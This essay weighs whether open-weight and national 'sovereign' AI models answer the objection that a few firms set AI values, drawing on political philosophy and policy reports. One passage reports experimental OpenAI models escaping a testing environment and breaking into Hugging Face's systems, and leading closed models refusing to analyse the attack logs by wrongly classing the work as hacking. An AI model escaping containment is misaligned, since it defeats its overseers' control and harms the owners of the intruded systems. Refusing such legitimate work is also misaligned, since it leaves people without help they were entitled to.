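# Do open-weight and national AI models answer the objection that a few firms set the world's AI values?

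## The objection, and the remedy that open-weight and national models offer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns extracted from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people in most countries now use them for schoolwork, medical questions, news and personal advice. A few companies make the leading models. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a web index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, firms in the United States and China developed virtually all of the world's top-ranked models. These firms also decide how their models answer questions on which people disagree. Critics object that the people who live with the answers never gave the firms the right to make those decisions.

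One reply is that nobody has to accept the firms' choices. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) but usually not the training data. Governments can also pay for national models that serve their own country or region. Whether this reply succeeds is partly a philosophical question and partly an engineering one, because values enter a model at several points, and a country that leaves one supplier does not gain control of every point.

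### Where values enter a model

Value-setting means deciding, through training, written rules or conditions of use, what an AI system treats as good, acceptable, true or forbidden. Suppose a user types, "I am eight weeks pregnant and do not want to be. What can I do?" France has guaranteed the freedom to have an abortion in its constitution since 2024. El Salvador forbids abortion in all circumstances, and its constitution recognises a human person from conception. A French health ministry would presumably want the answer to explain where to get an abortion and by when, while the Salvadoran government would want that information left out. Even a bare list of options would take a side, because it would count abortion as one of them.

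The developer first influences the answer through the pretraining text, the web pages, books and code that give the model its general abilities. The developer picks the sources and languages and filters out text it considers low-quality or harmful. If most of the text about abortion comes from American websites, the model will most readily reproduce the terms of the American dispute.

The next stage is instruction training, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on sample questions paired with good answers. Preference training usually follows. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. The experiments in *Value Drifts* (2025) give some idea of which stage matters more. The researchers took small versions of Llama 3, a model family from Meta, that had already gone through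 instruction training. They applied three preference-training algorithms using two popular public datasets, then measured the stances in the models' answers on abortion and other topics. The stances hardly moved, as the sample answers had largely fixed them. This result holds for those two datasets, and a developer whose raters consistently preferred one side of the abortion question might well see a larger shift. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values, cites earlier work in which preference data mostly rewarded providing information and much less often rewarded civic or prosocial values. This may partly explain why the stances moved so little.

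Developers also write rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These rules work mainly through training, when the developer uses them to produce sample answers or to grade the model's output. A rule to stay neutral on political controversies would affect the answer to the pregnant user only if somebody had classed her question as one, and France and El Salvador might disagree about whether it is.

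Three further layers lie outside the trained model. A system prompt is the instructions that the developer, or a company building a product on the model, places before every conversation. One line in it can stop the model from discussing abortion. Filters are separate programs that screen questions and answers and can block either. Conditions of use, often set out in an acceptable use policy, forbid certain uses by contract, and a developer can close the account of a clinic or ministry that breaks them.

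Not all of this value-setting is deliberate. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), many researchers default to the values that come with standard datasets and benchmarks, such as "helpful, honest and harmless", and rarely check whether the datasets embody them. So when critics say that firms "decide" the values of AI, "decide" has to include leaving a default in place.

### The objection in three premises

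1. A few firms, most of them in the United States and China, decide how AI systems used worldwide behave on contested matters.
2. The people affected in other countries have not authorised those firms to do so, either directly or through their representatives.
3. Power of this kind over people needs such an authorisation, or mandate.

It follows that the firms lack the right to the power they exercise, however well they exercise it.

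The evidence for concentration is strong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes advanced model development and large-scale computing as concentrated in a small number of countries. In 2022 Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, wrote that technology companies were making decisions about AI's values "largely unilaterally". *Decoding Alignment* quotes him and concludes that little has changed. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, describes the resulting political risk that a small group could set a powerful system's values and affect people who do not share them.

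Legitimacy, in this objection, means the right to exercise a given power over people, and Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, explains why good results do not establish it. Justifying a state means showing that a state of that kind is morally acceptable and better than having none. Showing that it is legitimate with respect to you means showing that it has a right to impose duties on you and enforce them. On the view Simmons takes from John Locke, this requires some actual dealing between you and the state, typically your free and informed consent. He compares the state with a business, which may be efficient and generous and treat its willing clients impeccably, but still gains no right to have you as a client. Likewise, a developer could give the pregnant user a careful and humane answer without gaining a right to settle what Salvadorans hear about abortion.

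*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adopts a sociological sense of legitimacy, in which a power is legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that it is. In this sense, popularity could give firms the right to set AI values. Simmons rejects accounts of this kind because a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrination. That worry applies with some force to AI, because people consult it about what to believe.

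Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, consider the legitimacy of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They too define legitimacy as a right to rule, and by ruling they mean issuing rules and rewarding compliance or penalizing noncompliance. People under a legitimate institution have reasons to comply that do not depend on the merits of each rule, just as a club member has reason to follow a club rule she thinks pointless. Their standard is less demanding than full justice or worldwide democracy, and they see no basis for the latter at present. They give the consent of democratic states limited weight, because a weak democracy hardly joins the WTO voluntarily if staying out would harm it badly, and because democratic governments tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. By the same reasoning, an American law on chatbots would give Salvadorans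 no say. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about public institutions, and no AI firm claims that users have a duty to obey it. But firms do write rules and cut off customers who break them, so they rule in this thin sense, though not in Simmons's stronger one.

Simmons admits that his Lockean view is the minority one in his field. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant, among whom he counts John Rawls and Thomas Nagel, tend to use the same arguments to justify an arrangement and to show that it is legitimate. On their view, an arrangement is legitimate if one can justify it to everyone who has to live under it. This standard would not obviously help the developers, who would need values that French and Salvadoran users could both reasonably accept. On abortion, it is hard to see what those values would be.

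A defender of the firms has a better target in the claim that value-setting needs a mandate at all. Suppose the critics rest that claim on coercion. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) sets out what they would then have to show: that a model's built-in norms can coerce its users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that a procedure run by experts could not. Even the possibility of coercion needs an argument. A user whose chatbot will not name a clinic can ask somewhere else, and a user who accepts the terms of service and stays looks rather like Simmons's willing client. Much depends on background conditions, above all on whether there is somewhere else to go. (The argument from consent is weaker for people who never signed up, such as the patients of a doctor who relies on the model.)

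### Switching, adapting and building

Open-weight and national models are meant to offer an alternative to the few firms' models. In political theory, exit means leaving a supplier or ruler for an alternative, rather than gaining a say in its decisions. A country or community can leave an AI developer by three routes.

It can switch to another developer's model, either as an online service or as downloaded weights. The choice of suppliers is widening. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes China, India and the Gulf states expanding what they offer to countries of the Global South. It can also adapt an open-weight model, which then becomes the base model, by continued pretraining on a large amount of new text or by fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples and preferences. Most of the recent versions of Singapore's SEA-LION were made this way. CSET, a research centre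 at Georgetown University, describes SEA-LION as a family of open models designed to represent Southeast Asia and its languages better. Or it can build a from-scratch model, without another developer's weights, as the Abu Dhabi firm Inception and its partners did in 2023 with the first version of Jais, a model for Arabic and English.

The routes differ in how many of the layers they put into local hands. The table lists who decides at each.

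| Layer | Closed model, used online | Open weights, run as they are | Open weights, adapted | From-scratch model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Developer | Developer | Developer, with local additions | Local builder |
| Sample answers, preferences, written rules | Developer | Developer | Developer, then local trainer | Local builder |
| System prompt | Developer or its business customer | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |
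| Filters | Mainly the developer | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |
| Conditions of use | Developer | Developer's licence | Base developer's licence, plus local terms | Local builder |

A ministry that downloads a model and runs it unchanged gains control of the prompt and the filters. It also inherits the base model's default values, topics and refusals, which show unless someone changes them. The right-hand column overstates local builders' control a little, because they often train on the same public web text and standard datasets as everyone else and may rent computing from a cloud company that sets its own conditions.

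### What governments have started

Governments that adapt existing models or build their own usually call the policy sovereign AI. The term has no agreed definition. The Atlantic Council's *Sovereign remedies* collects several, including one from a coalition under the UN Internet Governance Forum that centres on a country's ability to understand and develop AI systems while keeping control over them. CSET prefers the term "partial sovereignty", since real systems mix domestic and foreign parts. Preserving values or culture is one stated aim of sovereign AI, as in Singapore, but others are privacy, economic growth and national security. A government can therefore have an ambitious sovereign AI policy without being particularly interested in the values its chatbot's answers reflect.

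CNAS's index of such efforts listed 184 government-backed projects as of June 2026. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports that they span 67 countries, up from 16 governments in 2023. Forty per cent of those countries each back only one project.

The figure rests on three tests that CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) applies to each project. First, the project must have material government support, with both a documented instrument (a law, a contract, a grant agreement) and a real contribution such as money or computing time. Second, it must explicitly aim to treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, whether for security, the economy, or culture and language. Third, it must be substantial, which, where budgets are public, means at least $2 million of government money for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The count starts in December 2022,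 just after the release of ChatGPT, and excludes the United States and China. It also excludes governments that only buy access to a commercial model, even one fine-tuned for them, unless the purchase adds to domestic capability.

CNAS classes 59 per cent of the 184 projects as infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 per cent as models and 9 per cent as data. A note on the same page gives the number of model projects as about 63, slightly more than that percentage implies. Only 25 of these disclose a base model, and 14 of the 25 use Meta's Llama. The index page counts 21 projects that built models from scratch, a third of the model projects, while the August commentary gives a share of about 40 per cent; the two shares may be based on different totals. In the index's April edition, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in the newsletter Consensus Drift, 17 model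 projects built from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight base and four did both, so neither approach was clearly more common.

The index is limited as evidence for the remedy because it measures effort. It includes projects that governments have only announced, and CNAS warns that some of these may never materialise. It doesn't count how many people use each model or test whether the model's answers differ from those of its base model. It also omits local adaptation done without government money, which matters for communities without state support.

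### Six questions that decide whether the remedy works

1. Is the alternative good enough that people will use it? If the local model is much worse at medicine or law, the pregnant user will go back to the foreign one.
2. Can its values be changed? A Salvadoran fine-tune that still gives the base model's answer on abortion has changed the supplier and little else.
3. Can others restrict or withdraw it? Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was fear of an American "kill switch". Downloaded weights are harder to recall, but licences, later versions and chips still come from somewhere.
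4. Can everyone obtain it? An exit open to Singapore and Abu Dhabi may be closed to a poorer country, or to a language minority within a rich one.
5. Does it cover harm from other people's systems? A country that runs its own model still receives text, software and decisions that other models helped to produce elsewhere.
6. Does the local chooser have a mandate? Buchanan and Keohane argue that a state which violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on by consenting to something. Even where the government is an elected one, voters may never have had a say in how it trains a chatbot, and the woman asking the question may disagree with her own ministry as much as with a firm in California.

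## The view that freedom to switch answers the objection, in whole or in part

Some defenders of the firms accept that states need a mandate but deny that products do. A Salvadoran cannot decline Salvadoran law, so somebody has to authorise it on her behalf, but she can choose not to use a chatbot. If she, or someone acting for her, can also copy the chatbot's model, alter it and run the altered version without asking the developer, then on this view the developer doesn't rule her at all and needs a mandate no more than the publisher of a dictionary does. These defenders can therefore accept that a few firms decide how most AI behaves without anyone's authorisation, and still hold that the firms wrong no one.

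### Exit in place of a vote

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman describes two ways to react when an organisation you belong to or do business with disappoints you. You can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving it, which he calls voice, a distinction he had already used in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who want a mandate for AI values are asking for voice. Those who think freedom to switch answers the objection can reply that voice matters most where people cannot leave. On this view, citizens need a vote largely because leaving a country is so hard, and hardly anyone thinks a bakery's customers need one.

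On contested questions, exit even has an advantage over voting. Suppose all the world's users voted on how AI models should answer the woman who is eight weeks pregnant. The losing side would have to live with the other's answer. If France and El Salvador each adapt a downloaded model, neither has to persuade the other. Milton Friedman defended school vouchers on similar grounds, arguing that parents who could move a child to another school would not have to go through what he called "cumbrous political channels".

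Hirschman disliked that phrase. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he asks what democracy consists of, if not digging such channels and slowly improving them. He also saw that exit can suit a lazy monopoly, which may be glad to see its most vocal critics go. Private schools, on this account, drew off the parents who would otherwise have pressed hardest for better public ones. The engineers behind SEA-LION presumably know better than most people where foreign models go wrong in Southeast Asian languages. If they put their effort into their own model, the large developers could lose some of their best-informed critics, and Southeast Asians who go on using ChatGPT may be worse off. Leaving can also help those users, since a developer that fears losing a market has a reason to serve it better. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much revenue the developer would lose, and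 for small languages that is not much.

### Coercion as the trigger

Freedom to switch would explain why people can do without a vote. A debate about global inequality offers a reason to think that nobody owed them one. In *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, Blake (2001) argues that liberal principles can plausibly be read as requiring a concern with who has more and who has less only among people who live under the same coercive state. Because a state's laws reach into nearly every part of life and rest on force, they threaten people's ability to run their own lives, and the state owes its subjects a special justification.

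Nagel's argument in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) rests on authorship as well as coercion. According to the notes for *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a philosophy course at Pomona College, he holds that each member of a society is both subject to its coercive rules and one of the people in whose name it imposes them. No such authority exists above states, so Nagel leaves relations between countries to bargaining and to humanitarian duties, such as relieving extreme suffering and protecting basic rights.

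Neither account seems to cover an AI developer. OpenAI has no police, and it does not write its Model Spec in the name of the Salvadoran people. If so, it owes Salvadorans roughly what strangers owe one another, which means it must not harm them but does not have to give them a say.

This argument goes further than the two philosophers did. Both were writing about fair shares of wealth, and the question here is who may decide what a model treats as acceptable. Abizadeh (2010) comes closer in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, where he argues that a state's border controls are democratically legitimate only if the people subject to them, including foreigners, have a right to take part in the political process that produces them. (David Miller, to whom he is replying, rejects that conclusion and much of the account of coercion behind it.) If Abizadeh is right, coercion is enough to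 give people a claim to participate. But the argument from exit depends on coercion being the only thing that gives people such a claim, which doesn't follow. A man who bought every newspaper in a country would coerce no one by choosing the headlines, but many people would still question his right to choose them.

Nagel does make the stronger claim, for economic justice. But if his condition of authorship were applied to firms, a developer that consulted its users and claimed to speak for them would, oddly, have heavier duties than one that ignored them.

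Defenders of freedom to switch can reply to the newspaper example that people can start another newspaper. Whether this reply works for AI depends on whether people can build another model.

### What nobody can take back

The developer of a closed model can change the model, the price or the rules for its customers. With open models, "once weights are released, they cannot be recalled", according to *Open-weight AI* (2026), a World Economic Forum article that compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. Grogan (2026) draws the boldest political conclusion in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a single-author preprint. He argues that a government that holds the weights controls the capability on its own terms, because no vendor can withdraw it by changing a policy. He has American national security in mind, but the reasoning would apply equally to a health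 ministry in San Salvador.

The World Economic Forum article also reports a case in which exit worked as its defenders hope. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When its staff tried to reconstruct the attack, the leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because their safety rules wrongly classed the work as hacking. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A few developers' decisions about what to forbid had obstructed legitimate work, and Hugging Face got round them without needing anyone's permission. Few users could switch as easily, because Hugging Face's staff work with open models for a living.

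Only one particular model file is permanent, along with the values it inherited. If its developer keeps the next model closed, the file will slowly become outdated.

### Who makes the case now, and what they sell

On 24 July 2026 a large group of companies published an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open weights free customers from dependence on a single provider and let them control their own data, adapt models to their needs and run them where they like. It asks American policymakers to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. It also opposes sweeping limits on distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Like Grogan, the letter says that released weights are permanent, but it lists this among the "real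 and distinct risks" of openness, since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The letter supports only the factual half of the argument from exit, that customers can leave. It is about customers, most of them American organisations, and about American leadership. It does not address whether people in other countries have a claim against the firms that set AI values, so the philosophical half of the argument needs support from other sources.

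Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips and one of the signatories, comes closer to the question of values. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris in November 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford HAI brief, describes how Nvidia turned this idea into a product line. The company sells complete computing centres as "AI factories", and by the brief's count it had led or supported them in 25 countries by June 2026. It also promotes its own open-weight Nemotron models as a base for models that reflect local languages, cultures and regulation. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

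Several companies that signed the letter have a clear commercial interest in this argument. An organisation that runs its own model has to buy or rent chips. Nvidia and AMD sell them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also signed, rent them out. An employee of Reflection, another signatory, wrote the World Economic Forum article. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they make the companies unreliable sources on how easy it is to switch providers. OpenAI's signature is odd because, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, the company argues that real model independence is out of reach for most countries, which should aim instead for well-adapted access to OpenAI's models.

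### Hume's ship

John Locke argued that people who remain in a country tacitly consent to its government. In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume asks whether a poor peasant or artisan has a free choice to leave when he knows no foreign language or manners and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume writes that we might as well say a man consents to the captain's rule by staying on a ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he "must leap into the ocean, and perish" if he leaves.

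Beyond the ship example, Hume argues that a man tacitly consents only if he believes the matter depends on his choice, and people born under a government usually do not. A ruler may also forbid people to leave, as when Rome under Tiberius treated a knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime. Hume thinks the truest tacit consent is that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws.

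By these standards, staying with an AI supplier amounts to consent only for someone who knows there is a choice, knows roughly what the terms are, is free to leave and can afford to. A ministry that compares four models before signing a contract is something like Hume's settler, though even it will seldom learn what text the models were trained on. A student who uses the assistant that came with their phone, and has never heard that the company behind it wrote rules for it, is more like the sleeper.

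Unlike the passenger on Hume's ship, people who give up a chatbot have safe alternatives, such as search engines, books and doctors. For casual use, this seems to me a sufficient reply to Hume. This reply weakens as schools, employers and clinics build their services on a particular model, because the pupil or patient can then refuse the model only by refusing the service.

Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but because it was very rare, he inferred that government authority must have some other foundation. A defender of the firms could likewise base their authority on the usefulness of what they provide. But that would abandon the argument that people are free to switch, and it would face Simmons's point that even an excellent business has no right to have you as a client.

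### How costly exit can be before it stops counting

Hume's ship example rules out some easy answers about how expensive switching must be before staying no longer counts as consent, though it gives no figure in dollars. The passenger hasn't consented even though the captain did not make the sea. So an obstacle to leaving can undermine consent even if the supplier didn't create it, and a developer cannot defend itself by pointing out that it never stopped anyone from training a rival model. A fixed price won't work as the threshold either, because what people and countries can afford varies. Hume's peasant cannot afford a fare that a merchant would hardly notice, and the cost of adapting a model is likewise a heavier burden for a country with a tenth of Singapore's budget.

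Requiring that users lose nothing by switching would be too strict. Almost every switch involves some loss, and a person who gives up an excellent assistant for a decent one has still had a choice. A better test is whether the alternative is adequate, so that a clinic can still treat its patients properly and a ministry can still serve people in their own language. This test is fairly generous to open-weight and national models because they need not match frontier models to pass it. Benchmarks can partly show whether they pass.

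Market shares alone do not show whether customers are free to switch. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that three providers account for about 88 per cent of the calls that American enterprises' working software makes to AI models through online interfaces. Customers might stay with those three because they are satisfied or because moving is expensive, and the figure does not distinguish between these reasons. It may also miss firms that run downloaded weights on their own machines.

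The strong version therefore holds only for those who can actually switch. Hugging Face could, and so can a well-funded ministry with engineers. A community whose language no open model handles adequately is much less able to switch, so the demand for a mandate still stands for its members.

### Managing dependence instead of ending it

A more moderate view is that complete exit is unrealistic. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude that almost no country can feasibly control the entire AI supply chain. The chain runs from minerals and energy through chips, networks and data to models and applications, and a few countries or firms dominate some of its links. The report credits European Union member states with leadership in every layer except computing hardware,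 which is a large exception. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that even the two leading countries depend on others: the United States imports critical minerals for its chips, and China relies on American semiconductor technology.

Tanner and colleagues recommend what they call managed interdependence. A government lists what it depends on at each layer, decides where it can usefully intervene, buys from several suppliers and partners, and uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep its systems portable. The aim is to remain able to make independent decisions. They treat this as a matter of degree, and warn that sovereign AI can also serve protectionism or digital authoritarianism.

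Meinhardt and colleagues reach a similar position by examining the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and some smaller companies offer governments as sovereign. Many of these products keep data in the country or give local staff control of the machines, but they more often shift dependence than remove it, and some deepen it. The smaller companies also have foreign dependencies, and most localised models still start from American open weights. The researchers find that "sovereign" tends to describe where a system runs and under whose law, more than where its parts come from. For example, a model that runs on a Qatari company's computers in Doha, under Qatari law, can still give answers it learned during training in California.

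At the model layer, the brief recommends open weights as a meaningful way to reduce dependence, but notes that running open-weight models at scale usually requires proprietary hardware and cloud services.

(These writers have ties as well. Brookings and its partner list Amazon or its cloud arm, Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and one of the brief's authors is a consultant to Google. Both institutions state that donors do not determine their findings. A conclusion that governments should go on buying from large American firms, with safeguards, is nonetheless one those firms can live with.)

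### A formula for how open to be

Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consulting firm Accenture and write in a personal capacity, turn managed interdependence into a planning problem. They divide sovereignty into four pillars: data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M) and normative alignment (N), by which they mean embedding local languages, values and cultural priorities. Each pillar has a capacity between 0 and 1. Spending x on data, for example, yields

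D = 1 − e^(−ax)

where a measures how productively the country spends. Early money buys a lot of capacity and later money buys less. Model control gets a bonus, θDC, when data and computing are both strong, since neither is much use for training without the other. The sovereignty score S is a weighted average of the four capacities, with weights that add up to 1.

Openness (O) runs from 0, complete self-reliance, to 1, full integration into international networks. It brings benefits that tail off, g ln(1 + kO), and a cost of exposure that grows steadily, pO. The planner then maximises

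W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

within a budget. Here α is the weight on sovereignty as against openness, λ is the country's sensitivity to risk, and g, k and p set the size of the benefits and costs. Openness should rise until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

If the result falls below 0 or above 1, the planner stops at that limit.

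For India, Singh and Sengupta suppose an α of about 0.7. They give no values for the other terms, so the values used here, g = 1, k = 10 and λp = 0.5, are only illustrative. The best level of openness is then 0.3/0.5 − 0.1, or 0.5. The table shows how this result changes with the inputs.

| Illustrative case | α | λp | Best openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's assumed weight on sovereignty | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
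| Heavier weight on sovereignty | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Heavier weight, with guarantees that halve the exposure cost | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Lighter weight on sovereignty | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 (the formula gives 1.1) |

The case with guarantees resembles Singh and Sengupta's account of the Gulf. They think that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates put a high weight on sovereignty, and that assurances such as those in Microsoft's 2024 deal with the Abu Dhabi firm G42 reduce the risk of staying open. They conclude that complete self-reliance and complete openness are rarely the best choice. This conclusion depends on the numbers put into the formula, because with a lower weight on sovereignty, complete openness is the best choice under the same formula.

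The treatment of values is more troubling, because a planner who follows the model may spend nothing on them. Singh and Sengupta tell planners to fund a pillar only if its first rupee returns more than a threshold, which is the cost to society of raising a rupee of public money divided by α. Estimates of that cost for India run from 1.54 to 2.17, so with α at 0.7 the threshold is between 2.2 and 3.1. The first rupee spent on normative alignment returns its weight multiplied by its productivity, a. Suppose a is 10. With a weight of 0.25, the return is 2.5, which exceeds the lower threshold, and the planner stops spending once N reaches 0.12 on a scale that ends at 1. With a weight of 0.2, the return is 2.0, and the planner spends nothing on local values. At the upper threshold, neither weight is enough. The comparison also assumes that somebody has decided what a point of sovereignty is worth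 in rupees. Because S is a sum, a country can offset the lack of spending on local values by building data centres, and get a respectable score even though its models keep all their original values.

A less visible assumption is that a single number can represent all forms of openness, so a country that imports chips but writes its own rules can score the same as one that makes chips but adopts foreign rules. Another is that control over models depends only on domestic spending, data and computing. But most recent versions of SEA-LION began with an open-weight base model from elsewhere, so openness helped Singapore get its own model.

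Somebody also has to choose the formula's weights. Singh and Sengupta suggest that ministries, state governments, academics and civil society score the priorities, a process they call politically sensitive but methodologically straightforward. But elsewhere in the paper they ask whose values a sovereign system embeds, and with how much democratic legitimacy, which someone has to settle before using the formula.

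### Whether this answers the objection

Singh and Sengupta's practical advice does more to answer the objection than the formula it accompanies. They recommend that India keep importing chips and taking part in open-source projects, while running sensitive public services on domestic machines, writing exit terms into its contracts and keeping domestic fallbacks for critical work. A government with a tested fallback can refuse a supplier's terms, unlike the weak states that Buchanan and Keohane had in mind. If it knows the terms and signs anyway, it has authorised the supplier in something like the way Hume's settler accepts a new prince. To that extent, managed interdependence supplies some of the missing mandate, at least for people whose government can fairly claim to act for them.

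Freedom to switch answers the objection unevenly. No contract can change the text a base model was pretrained on. Bargaining power also varies, and even rich countries have less than they might expect. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI decided on its own to shelve Stargate UK, its planned British data-centre project.

Followers of Nagel could reply that bargaining is all anyone owes to outsiders, and that a poor bargain does not usurp anyone's authority. But Nagel describes bargaining as what remains between parties who share no common authority, and he does not claim that it gives either party a right to govern the other. If a developer's rules in practice decide what a Salvadoran clinic can tell its patients, and the clinic has no adequate alternative, it is still an open question what gives the developer that right. Managed interdependence reduces the number of clinics in that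 position and the number of decisions others make for them. I think that is worth having, but it narrows the objection without answering it.

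## The view that reliance on a supplier's goodwill is still domination

A ministry that manages its dependence well can refuse some of a supplier's terms, but it has to trust the supplier to behave decently on the rest. Republican political theorists, who are named after the Roman republic and not the American party, object to having to trust. They hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, even if no one uses that power, and they call this condition domination. If they are right, a developer could publish excellent open-weight models every year and still dominate the countries that rely on them.

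### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave this idea its most influential modern form in *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012). His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, the slave is free for as long as the kindness lasts. In *What Is Republicanism* (2024), an interview with Groupe d'études géopolitiques, Pettit explains the Roman view that a slave was subjected simply by having a master, while the law protected a citizen's choices in matters central to human life. He gave the magazine Persuasion a later example, from the 1760s. When the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, it also declared that it could impose such taxes on the American colonies whenever it wished, and the colonists resented the declaration despite their relief.

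Hamilton (2025) applies these ideas to AI in *Digital Domination*, starting from Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it could interfere in some of the other's choices "with impunity and at will". Domination is therefore a matter of degree. Interference has to be more or less deliberate and has to worsen the other person's options, so someone who happens to take your favourite seat on the metro has not interfered with you in this sense.

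Whether a power to interfere counts as domination depends on what "at will" means. The political theorist Robert Taylor writes in *Exit Left* (2017) that in 1997 Pettit counted interference as arbitrary unless it tracked the interests and ideas of the person who suffered it. By 2012, according to Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Pettit had replaced this test with one of whether that person controls the interference. Suppose you drink too much, and you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet on condition that she returns it only 24 hours after you ask. If she refuses to return it tonight, she is following your instructions, so she does not dominate you. If she withheld it only out of kindness, she would dominate you. Pettit thinks acting on moral principle would not change this, because people sometimes do what they believe is wrong, so her power must be checked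 from outside.

OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec and Anthropic can rewrite its constitution, so by this republican standard neither document protects users from domination, even if the company sincerely means what it wrote. A promise to keep publishing weights doesn't protect them either unless someone can enforce it.

Republicans can also explain what is wrong with one man buying every newspaper in a country, even if he coerces nobody. He could hide any story from readers whenever he liked, and he would answer to no one. If developers have a comparable power over what people can find out, they need either a check on it or a mandate for it, even though they have no police.

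### From persons to states

Roman republicans distinguished domination by the state, *imperium*, from domination by private parties, *dominium*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A Californian company's power over the Salvadoran health ministry fits neither pattern very well, because it is a private party's power over a state. Pettit has extended his ideal to whole peoples, who should be free from domination by other states and by global bodies. Laborde and Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State*, argue that globalisation has created unchecked powers through which other states and non-state actors can dominate a state, and that its citizens then face domination too. So the woman who is eight weeks pregnant depends on the developer if her clinic can run its chatbot only while the developer is willing, even if she never accepted the developer's terms of service.

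Pettit holds that only states that represent their people can complain of domination by outsiders. *The Domination of States* disputes this restriction, arguing that whoever dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their power to give themselves a different constitution. On Pettit's view, the rulers of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, could not complain that foreign AI suppliers dominate their state. But if those suppliers did dominate it, the paper's argument implies that they would also dominate Emiratis, at least in that respect.

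Hamilton's examples are algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. In one, a man shopping for an engagement ring opens a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he cannot influence. Hamilton argues that states acting alone struggle to hold the companies to account because the companies work across borders and innovate faster than legislators can respond. His examples don't show how common such effects are. They also concern systems that, unlike open-weight models, users cannot copy.

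### Weights already downloaded

Applying the definition to a ministry's AI system means asking who has power over the system, which choices that power affects, and what checks it. The answers differ between a model the ministry already has and one it hopes to get.

| Model | Who could interfere | In which choices | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, used online | Developer and its government | Whether the ministry has a service at all, and how it answers | Contract, rival suppliers |
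| Weights already downloaded | Nobody from a distance, unless a licence or a hidden behaviour gives someone a hold | Running and retraining that model | Possession of the file |
| Next open-weight model | Developer and its government | Whether the ministry can upgrade | Rival suppliers, any enforceable right of access |

Because the developer cannot recall the file, its power over that model largely ends with the download. The file has no will of its own. Sparks and Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms therefore cannot be dominating agents, though they accept that an algorithm can transmit its creators' will. The file still contains the developer's defaults, which the ministry had no part in choosing. But the developer chose them once, which is different from having a standing power to choose again. If a Salvadoran model keeps a Californian view of abortion, the developer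 has influenced Salvadorans without dominating them, provided the ministry can retrain the model.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) discusses an argument by the open-source advocate Stefano Maffulli about the GPL, a software licence that lets users copy and alter a program. He argues that the GPL protected users from vendors but left them dependent on scarce expert developers, without whom most people could not use these rights. AI coding assistants can now provide much of that expertise. The paper limits this point to assistants that are themselves open. A ministry that needs a closed assistant to retrain its open-weight model depends on the goodwill of another supplier.

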